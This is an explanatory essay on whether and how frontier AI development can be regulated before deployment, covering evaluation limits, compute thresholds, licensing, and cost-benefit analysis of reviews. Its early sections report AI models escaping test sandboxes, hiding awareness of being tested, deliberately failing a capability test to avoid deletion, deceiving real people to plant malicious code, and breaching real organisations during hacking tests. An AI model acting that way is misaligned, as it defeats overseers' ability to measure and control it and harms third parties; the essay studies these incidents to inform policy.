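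Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 illustrate the difficulty of measuring risk before release. The company put the model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low, but acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

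The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that Anthropic has trained its models to behave better, or that the models have become better at recognising this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about which explained the improvement in models newer than Mythos 5.

Anthropic has looked for awareness of being tested inside the model as well as in what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 took the situation for a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5, released earlier in the year, was 32%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in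 which direction. A developer could partly address this by running the same scenario with more and less obvious signs of a test and comparing the results.

Counting only the suspicions a model writes down would underestimate how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to conceal such awareness better.

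A model can also manipulate a capability evaluation. IAPS describes one that worked out the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. A regulator who relied on that score would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

### What imperfect tests can support

These problems weaken evidence that a model is safe much more than evidence that it is dangerous. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network once, it has that ability, regardless of how many other trials it failed or whether it detected that the network was fake.

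Bad behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model might do something in a simulation that it would refuse to do to real people. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software by deceiving real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the episode in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. This will produce some false alarms, which have their own drawbacks.

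Other requirements make an accident less likely without anyone needing to know how likely it was before. An inspector can check that a test computer has no connection to the internet, that copies of the model are encrypted, or that an AI agent cannot change important software without a person's approval. The US Navy relies on this kind of verifiable evidence for its submarines. A test environment with no outside connection would have prevented the attempt on real people in July. These requirements help less once customers have the model.

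A developer can also gather evidence by releasing a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to a few trusted customers and finally to everyone. Real work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested, and it lasts longer than a test. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before deployment are necessary but that developers should rely more on staged deployment and monitoring. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still rated the model's overall risk "very low", though it acknowledged errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

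If a thousand trusted customers each gave a model 30 tasks a day, it would complete 3 million tasks in 100 days. If there were no failures, and the developer would have noticed any that occurred, it could rule out a failure rate above one in a million for customers like these. It would still know little about the failure rate when criminals use the model, because it deliberately excluded them from the trial.

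The arithmetic also limits which harms a developer should study in this way. Ruling out a failure rate of *d* takes 3/*d* trials, in which a model that failed at exactly that rate would fail three times on average. A developer can reasonably accept three wrong invoices to learn the failure rate, but not three catastrophes. Staged release can therefore measure the rate of small failures directly, but for large ones the developer has to watch for lesser warning signs and hope that they come first. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot withdraw it after release.

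### How much certainty each kind of rule needs

How serious these limits are depends on what a regulator has to know before acting. Licensing appears twice in the table because an authority can ask for two very different things.

| Form of control | What officials need to know | Can they find out now? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the developer tested and found | Yes |
| Duty to assess and reduce risk | Which precautions make a dangerous result less likely | Often, by testing with and without them |
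| Outside testing | Whether someone independent gets the same results | Yes, with enough time and access |
| Power to block | That the model has a dangerous ability, or that harm is imminent | Often for an ability, but rarely for imminent harm |
| Licence for meeting fixed conditions | That the required safeguards are in place | Yes, for many safeguards |
| Licence for proving safety | That the chance of catastrophe is below a set limit | Not for a frontier model |
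| Prohibition | Which systems the ban covers | Only if the ban depends on something testable |

The first half of premise 4 is therefore true enough for most of the laws and bills under discussion. It is false for a licence that requires a developer to prove that the chance of catastrophe is below, say, one in a million a year. No developer could honestly obtain such a licence, so the requirement would work as a ban until the science improved. To license frontier models today, an authority would have to judge them on safeguards it can inspect, on whether they have demonstrated certain abilities, and on how cautiously the developer plans to expand access.

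Some models' test results are unclear. A model that failed 40 hacking exercises, for example, might still succeed at 7% of similar ones. If the government only had the power to block a release, it would probably lose in court and the model would go on sale. If the developer needed a licence, the authority could make it wait and run another thousand exercises. If the model failed all of those too, its success rate on similar exercises would probably be below 0.3%, and the authority would have to decide whether that was low enough.

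## Whether AI development can be regulated before deployment

The second half of premise 4 is that regulators can find and reach the people who create the danger. To regulate development, regulators have to find a model while it is still inside a company, possibly before most of the staff have used it.

### Why start before deployment

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, explains why regulating a model only at release may be too late. Waiting would be easier for regulators because release makes the model public, but dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, and misuse is hard to prevent once people have the model. The abilities can also spread quickly if somebody publishes, steals or reproduces the model. The paper proposes safety standards, a duty to register with the government and report to it, and enforcement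 powers that might include licensing.

Theft is a serious problem because a trained model is a computer file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file gets the model without paying for the training, on which the developer may have spent over $100 million. Publishing the weights before anyone has noticed a dangerous ability is as hard to undo as theft.

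Rules that begin at release also do not cover internal deployment, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened even earlier, during testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models that hacked Hugging Face in July were in internal tests, and that one was a research prototype it never intended to release. A law that applied only at release would never have covered that prototype. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that activity leading up to the breach began in May, although the main attack started on July 8. If the law had required OpenAI to monitor its tests and report trouble, somebody might have intervened weeks earlier.

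On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. One of the models was an unreleased research model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says its own Claude models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the organisations had not noticed the access.

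An unreleased model can also be dangerous because of what people could learn from it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. If someone had stolen one of the models involved, they might have been able to repeat the discovery before any rule about release applied.

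This episode is also evidence against stopping such work. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding similar ones. They have an interest in this argument, but the public would hardly be safer if a criminal had found the weaknesses first. The events of 2026 therefore make a stronger case for rules on how developers test and guard their models than for a ban on training them.

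### Scherer's four obstacles

Scherer preferred voluntary certification to direct control largely because of four features of AI research:

- It can be *discreet*, needing little visible infrastructure.
- It can be *diffuse*, with people in many places working on one component.
- It can be *discrete*, with separate parts that people design at different times without coordinating.
- It can be *opaque*, so that outsiders cannot see how the system works or find its defects.

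In 2016, someone with an ordinary computer and an internet connection could contribute to an AI project from what Scherer called "a garage, a dorm room, or the lobby of a train station". His example of work spread across many places was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries made 19 changes to it. They could not know who would use their code or for what.

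A car also contains about 30,000 parts from many companies, but manufacturers and mechanics understand how they fit together. Scherer doubted that AI systems would be as transparent. Much of their code was secret, and a company might unknowingly build on a component with a serious flaw.

Scherer also thought it would be hard to define what the law covered. People once treated chess as a mark of intelligence, then changed their minds when computers became good at it. Defining AI as a machine that pursues goals might include a simple stamping machine. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that can do tasks requiring intelligence in a person, which he admitted was circular. One response, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is that governments already regulate "energy" and "medicine" even though those words are vague, and that the statute should define AI broadly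 and let regulators decide what deserves their attention. That might work for AI in general, but a company about to spend $100 million on training needs to know beforehand whether a rule applies to it.

Finally, Scherer warned that companies could move their research abroad if the rules at home became too intrusive. Moving would be cheap because the work needed little equipment, and the advantages of leading in AI would give companies a strong reason to move.

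Even so, Scherer thought regulation was possible, because large companies and governments would probably do most of the important work. In 2014, Google paid $500 million for the British AI company DeepMind, and most other large technology companies had major AI projects. Anyone could write code, but these companies had more money and staff. He added that their advantage would matter most if computing power proved crucial, since governments, research institutions and large companies ran most of the world's fastest computers.

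Computing power did prove crucial. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies are developing frontier AI, and that their systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The people who train each model mostly work under contract for one company, so the work is neither discreet nor diffuse in Scherer's sense. It is still opaque, because even the developers can't fully explain how their models work.

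Scherer was too pessimistic about state regulation. He expected a state legislature to reach only a small fraction of AI research because the work could move so easily. But California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and several leading developers have their headquarters in California.

His four obstacles still apply to people who alter a model someone else trained. The MIT researchers could have worked from a dorm room when they removed the safeguards from Meta's model for about $200.

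### The size of a training run

A regulator's chance of finding a training run depends largely on how much equipment it needs. If training takes *C* operations, each chip performs *r* useful operations a second and the run lasts *T* seconds, then

number of chips = *C* / (*r* × *T*).

At California's threshold, *C* is 10^26. A realistic value of *r* is 4 × 10^14, about 40% of the rated maximum of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw over 22 megawatts, roughly as much as 18,000 American homes. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million.

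A developer could not easily hide the purchase of so much equipment, but this calculation describes only the first model to reach a given level of ability. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. The table shows what would happen to the same 90-day run if efficiency continued to triple annually and neither the chips nor their price changed.

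| Years after the first model | Chips needed | Power for the chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 22 megawatts | $140 million |
| 2 | 3,600 | 2.5 megawatts | $15 million |
| 4 | 400 | 280 kilowatts | $1.7 million |
| 6 | 44 | 31 kilowatts | $190,000 |

Many companies could afford the training run after two years, and a university department might be able to after four. Better chips would lower the cost further.

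Suppose a regulator could reliably find any run that used at least 1,000 chips. Reducing the number of chips needed from 32,000 to 1,000 takes five halvings, or just over three years at eight months each. Ho and colleagues gave a range of five to 14 months for each halving, so the regulator might have anywhere from two years to nearly six. The lower end seems more likely now than it would have in 2023, when their data end, because AI systems have since begun to do much of the research that makes training more efficient.

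Even a large training run may be hard to recognise from outside. The biggest AI data centres now use far more than 22 megawatts, and an inspector at the gate can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, the regulator needs records from the developer or the company that rents out the chips.

### What a compute threshold misses

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's threshold is 10^26. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 US Senate bill uses the same threshold as California and would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request.

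First, efficient models can fall below a fixed threshold. If training efficiency triples every year, matching the abilities of today's 10^26-operation model will take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year, well below California's threshold. The requirement will fall below the European threshold after a little more than two years.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown how much a developer could do below both thresholds. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, that used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about

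6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

a third of the European threshold. The further training that produced R1 probably added much less than this.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1 improved when it had more time to reason before answering. The much smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but it could beat many frontier models at programming. Developers can also run dozens of small models together on one task, and the group may do things that no single model could.

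The total depends on what the law counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate text for it to learn from, and 10^25 on a failed part of the training. The whole project takes 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold, but the main run alone is below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit the training records, which would do little to improve safety.

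A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^26 operations, including many models well behind the frontier. Legislators tried to avoid this in California's vetoed SB 1047 by covering a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* criticises this double test because falling prices would have exempted increasingly powerful models. It cites a projection that a training run of 10^26 operations would drop in cost from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the price fell at a steady rate, such a run would have cost less than $100 million by the middle of 2025. In 2029, a developer could have used three times as many operations and still been exempt. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027,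 but it could not have lowered the dollar threshold.

An earlier version of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. That clause would have dealt with gains in efficiency, but legislators removed it under pressure from the industry. *Boiler Wrecks* also describes a hypothetical small model trained only on material about weapons. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 0.3% of the compute in the bill's threshold, and a specialised model might need even less. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, replied that no regulation could reach such models.

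These critics want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to keep covering the same ability would have to fall as training became more efficient, while one meant to cover only the frontier would have to rise as the leading developers used more computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations would be about 10^25 after two years if it followed ability, and well over a hundred times higher than that if it followed the frontier. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes, so legislators have to choose between them.

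A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, but officials would have to wait until the ability appeared, possibly halfway through training, and someone would have to test for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a law would give developers a reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Officials could identify these companies before a particular model existed.

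Some advocates of regulating AI developers as companies compare AI with finance. A drugmaker's conduct doesn't usually make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the FDA can assess one drug at a time. But a mistake in how a bank runs its business can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so American law regulates many financial firms as companies. Much of the danger from AI likewise comes from the developer's conduct. A developer might guard a valuable training method badly and let a foreign rival steal it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have two models that are dangerous when used together, even though each is harmless alone.

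The Hugging Face incident supports this argument. Several OpenAI models took part, and the company was running them without some of its usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. An inspector who examined only one finished model would have learned little about how OpenAI ran its tests, whereas a supervisor of the whole company could have asked who was watching the tests and how that person would stop one.

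This approach would also spare small companies and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on a handful of developers. An American company could not escape the law just by training a model in a rented data centre abroad, because it would still be an American company.

However, the spending trigger misses developers who cheaply reproduce what leading models can do. In the table of training costs, a run that matches the first model's abilities two years later costs $15 million, or 1.5% of the trigger. Companies could also dispute which expenses count as research, or divide the work among several firms, though Ball and Ramakrishnan would let the law treat closely related companies as a group.

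California's SB 53 uses training compute to identify frontier developers, then applies its heaviest duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that had raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything would be exempt from those duties. A threshold based on spending would cover such a company, which matters if the aim is to regulate models before anyone buys them.

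| How the law chooses what to regulate | When officials can apply it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | When a developer plans a run | Efficient models, and abilities that come from longer reasoning |
| Training compute and cost together | When a developer plans a run | The same, plus larger runs as computing becomes cheaper |
| The company's spending | Before a particular model exists | Cheap followers and thieves |
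| The company's revenue | After it has made enough sales | Rich laboratories with no product |
| A dangerous ability | After somebody finds it | Abilities that nobody has tested for |

The best trigger for rules on development is probably a company's spending, with a compute threshold to cover unusually large training runs by anyone else. Neither would cover a small model built for one dangerous purpose.

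### Notice and approval of training runs

Regulators could require developers to give notice of each large training run or to wait for approval before starting it. The United States briefly required notice under President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about training that used more than 10^26 operations, and to report how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests found. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10^25 operations.

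Notice helps officials know where to look, but it doesn't stop the developer from continuing. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar. Developers would then need permits, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The regulator could adjust the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed and would have complete access to developers' data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

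A regulator deciding whether to approve a training run has no model to test. The application can show how many chips the developer will use, what data it has collected and how it will protect the weights, but not what the finished model will be able to do. The regulator can therefore ensure that the developer has good security and a plan for testing, and can set conditions for stopping, but can't establish that the model will be safe.

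The bill's ban has a similar problem. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A developer may not know whether a model will meet this definition until training ends, and people could reasonably disagree about whether some models already do.

Other proposals would pause *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether such a pause would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve training software, or only an agent that runs its own experiments and chooses the best results. AI now writes much of the code at leading developers, so a broad definition would stop much ordinary work. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious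 about new regulation, finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, though he is unsure who would set the criteria.

The most promising point for an approval rule seems to be when there is a model to test but the company has not yet given it to the staff who would rely on it. The developer could keep the model in isolation until outside testers had examined it, then widen access in stages. The rule would need to cover the tests themselves, since both sets of incidents in July happened during testing.

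The federal government's voluntary review starts too late to regulate AI development, because it is scheduled relative to a model's release date. Officials had considered a 90-day review instead of a 30-day one, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. But even a 90-day review would have missed a prototype that the developer never intends to release, like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

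Regulators also need a way to find developers who don't apply for approval. This is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and a few cloud companies rent them out in large quantities. A law could require these suppliers to report customers who obtain thousands of chips. Officials could then compare the reports with the applications, much as tax inspectors compare an employer's records with a worker's return. They could detect a training run on 32,000 chips this way, but not one on 400, which would be too few to report.

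### Distillation, open weights and other countries

A company may not need a large training run if it can learn from somebody else's model. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of a more capable one. DeepSeek did this with R1, using about 800,000 examples to further train several smaller models that other companies had published. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, beat o1-mini on several tests. Training the original model had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and distillation added very little to that total.

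A regulator watching for large training runs would have no reason to notice the distillation. The larger model's developer has a better chance, because it can look for accounts that collect enormous numbers of the model's answers. But this works only if the model runs on the developer's own computers. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could download the model and collect answers privately.

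Open-weight models also limit what one country can do alone. In late 2026 the best of them are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. An American permit system could delay an American company's model, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing one with the same abilities. IEET considered diffuse development one of the two most serious obstacles on Scherer's list because it calls for international coordination, which past efforts on climate change and nuclear proliferation gave little reason to expect. Scherer thought a treaty unlikely until countries had their own regulatory systems or agreed that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. On that view, national rules could be a step towards a treaty even if they do little by themselves.

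The danger that companies will move abroad is smaller than Scherer feared, at least for developers of the most advanced models. A company can't quickly move tens of thousands of chips and the power supply they need, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, so a company that left could escape them only by giving up its European customers. These measures have much less effect on a foreign developer that already has enough chips and gives its model away.

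### How long control could last

The second half of premise 4 is true of the few companies that train the most capable models. Regulators can identify them, inspect how they protect and test their models, and require approval before staff use a new model. The claim is mostly false of people who distil, steal or alter a model afterwards, so rules on development can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it.

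The length of the delay depends on how the ability spreads. If other developers had to train their own models from scratch, regulators might have about three years before a training run became too small to detect. If the ability first required 10^27 operations instead of 10^26, they would have about two more years. But if foreign developers keep publishing open-weight models that are only months behind the leading ones, the ability will be freely available long before small runs can produce it.

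A delay of months could still be valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses six months after their models did, the two companies might be ready in time, but an organisation that needed three years to replace its cryptography would not be.

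## The costs of regulating too early or too much

Delaying a model's release by a few months protects people only if the model is dangerous. If it is safe, the delay only keeps people from using it. Premise 5 is that the gains from acting early exceed losses of this kind.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Nobody could have predicted their larger effects with enough confidence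 to restrict cars, and by the time people understood those effects, whole cities depended on driving.

Regulators of AI face the same dilemma over a shorter period. Before release, a company can retrain or withhold a model, but has only test results to guide it. A year later the harm may be obvious, but by then hospitals and banks may rely on the model. Unlike carmakers, developers of frontier models replace their products every few months, so a regulator who gets the rules wrong for one model can correct them for the next, provided the mistake did no lasting damage.

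Collingridge recommended that governments choose options that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly, rather than simply wait. By that standard, a 30-day review is better than a permanent ban, and releasing a model in stages is better than publishing its weights.

### Britain's Red Flag laws

Opponents of early rules on AI often cite Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

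Parliament was worried about accidents involving the vehicles of the time, steam traction engines weighing up to 14 tons. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that members had heard of fatal accidents in narrow lanes. But railway companies and horse-drawn carriage operators, who stood to lose customers, had also lobbied hard for strict limits. One member, Mr Ayrton, objected that an engine travelling through London at two miles an hour might obstruct more traffic than one doing ten.

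The law made no exception for light vehicles, and in 1881 a court applied it even to a steam tricycle. Parliament had dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front. In January 1896, a policeman in Kent stopped a motorist named Arnold for driving his imported Benz at about eight miles an hour with nobody walking ahead. Arnold paid over £4 in fines and legal costs, according to Motor Sport's *Red Flag*. Later that year, a new Act raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

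These laws can have delayed petrol cars in Britain by only about a decade, since Karl Benz built his first car in 1885 and one of his cars reached Britain in 1888. Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* puts the delay at a few years, and adds that Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles by 1914. British engineers also had less reason to develop petrol engines, because they had cheap coal and efficient steam engines. Commentators have long claimed that the laws held Britain back for three decades and deprived it of an early lead over France, Germany and the United States, but *Boiler Wrecks*, which repeats the claim, doesn't try to prove it.

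Steam vehicles may have lost more, since the limits applied to them for the full 31 years. But regulation had helped them at first. An 1861 Act gave them legal recognition and freed them from discriminatory tolls, and their numbers then grew faster (Nicholson, 1982, *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*).

Parliament had good reason to regulate 14-ton engines in 1865, but it was wrong to keep the same rule in force after people had built one-ton cars. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) instead argues that regulators tend to treat new dangers like familiar ones, and that officials made cars go slowly because they knew about runaway horses. The example is a poor one because the Act was older than the motor car, but AI regulators could easily make this mistake. An official who has spent years on computer security will probably think of testing a model for hacking before testing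 it for a danger that nobody has met yet.

### Nuclear power and coal

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives nuclear power as a more serious example. It says that excessive regulation arguably kept cheap, clean energy off the market, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result.

They give no calculation, but the part about pollution is easy to support. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, almost all from air pollution, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If it would replace coal power, each year of delay in opening it would cause about 200 additional deaths.

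It is much harder to show that regulation caused the delays. The cost of building an American reactor rose several times over between the late 1960s and the 1980s, partly because regulators changed their requirements during construction and builders had to redo finished work. But utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. A 2020 study led by researchers at MIT found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in costs, and that falling productivity on building sites also contributed. South Korea also licenses its reactors but kept costs down by repeating a few standard designs.

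Lighter regulation might also have led to more accidents, and accidents lead to reactor closures too. Germany shut eight reactors within months of the Fukushima disaster and the rest by 2023. The economist Stephen Jarvis and his colleagues estimated that replacing this power, largely with coal, caused about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. Those deaths support Winter and Bullock's view that giving up nuclear power is dangerous, but the shutdown followed the kind of disaster that strict rules are supposed to prevent.

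Two lessons for AI seem fairly safe to draw. Regulators should avoid changing requirements once a developer has begun an expensive training run, and they should compare a new model with what people would otherwise use, as Huber urged for old and new risks generally.

### Medicines that arrived late

Delaying a medicine can cause deaths more directly. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 amendments, and concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. Critics replied that the number had fallen in other countries too, and that many of the missing drugs would have had little benefit.

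The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to measure the harm done by delaying a drug's approval. British doctors began prescribing it in 1970, and the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save about 10,000 lives a year in the United States, where the FDA had not approved it. By 1975, however, British doctors had discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs proved safer, but the FDA didn't approve one for preventing deaths after a heart attack until 1981. American caution protected patients from practolol's side effects, but many of them probably died because they had to wait for a drug of this kind.

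In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, who worked to deadlines. Reviews became much quicker. Tomas Philipson and other economists later estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved and then withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, found with other colleagues that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems afterwards.

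Regulators also have a personal reason to be slow. An official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain the decision to Congress, but patients who die while a good drug is under review rarely know it exists. Officials reviewing AI models would have the same incentive.

### When a review is worth its cost

All these cases involve weighing the harm that a rule prevents against the benefits it delays or blocks. For AI, a review before release is worthwhile if

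*p* × *d* × *L* > *D* + *F*,

where *p* is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe, *d* is the share of such models that the review would catch and stop, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, *D* is the cost of the delay, and *F* is the average cost of wrongly blocking safe models.

Suppose a model would benefit the public by $5 million a day, so a 30-day review costs $150 million in delay. There is also a 1% chance that the reviewers will block the model although it is safe, which would waste $5 billion of benefits, or $50 million on average. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the loss would be $500 billion, and the review catches half of all dangerous models. It therefore prevents an average loss of

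0.001 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $250 million,

which is $50 million more than it costs. If the review caught only 30% of dangerous models, it would prevent $150 million of losses and cost $50 million more than it was worth. It breaks even at 40%.

The tests are so unreliable that nobody can say with confidence whether a real review would catch 30% or 50%. The share also falls if a thief already has a copy of the model, or if a foreign company is about to publish an equally dangerous one.

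A longer review normally catches more, but only up to a point. In this example, each extra day costs $5 million, and so does each percentage point by which *d* falls short, so an extra day is worthwhile only if it raises *d* by at least one point. The table compares three lengths of review, using invented but plausible figures for how much each would catch.

| Length of review | Dangerous models caught | Average loss prevented | Cost of delay and false alarms | Net gain |
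|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 30% | $150 million | $125 million | $25 million |
| 30 days | 50% | $250 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| 60 days | 60% | $300 million | $350 million | –$50 million |

The rule leaves out some important considerations, including that some catastrophes are permanent while a month's delay is temporary. A government that reviews a system before release can still allow the release later, and keeping that option open has value beyond the average loss prevented.

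Benefits to third parties are also easy to miss, because they don't appear in anyone's accounts. If a model would find flaws in hospital software, delaying its release leaves patients who never paid for it less protected in the meantime. But review also benefits third parties, because when reviewers find a dangerous ability in one model, every other developer learns to look for it.

The largest gap is doubt about *p*. Suppose half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and the other half at 1%. With *d* at 50%, the review prevents $25 million of losses if the first group is right and $2.5 billion if the second is. An official who trusted both groups equally would use the average of 0.505%, which gives about $1.3 billion and easily justifies the review. The higher estimate accounts for almost all of that average, so serious doubt about a small risk usually strengthens the case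 for a review. For the same reason, anyone can change the result by proposing a high enough estimate.

### The case for precaution and its limits

Arbel and colleagues argue that when nobody can put reliable probabilities on a catastrophe, governments should stop relying on averages and choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad, a strategy called *maximin*. They think this strategy is well suited to AI because AI's future is uncertain and hundreds of experts have warned of disaster.

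Taken literally, though, maximin is a poor argument for a review. In the example, the worst outcome without a review is a loss of $500 billion. The worst outcome with one is that a dangerous model gets through anyway, and society loses the same $500 billion plus the cost of the delay. Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, so a regulator who followed it would choose no review. It can justify only measures that rule out the worst outcome, which probably means a ban, and Arbel and colleagues say they don't want to ban AI research.

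A milder version works better. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, would keep cost-benefit analysis but give more weight to worst-case outcomes. If officials counted catastrophic losses at double their value, even the 30-day review that catches only 30% of dangerous models would be worth $300 million and pass the cost-benefit test. Kolt doesn't say how large the weight should be, and in a close case the decision depends on it.

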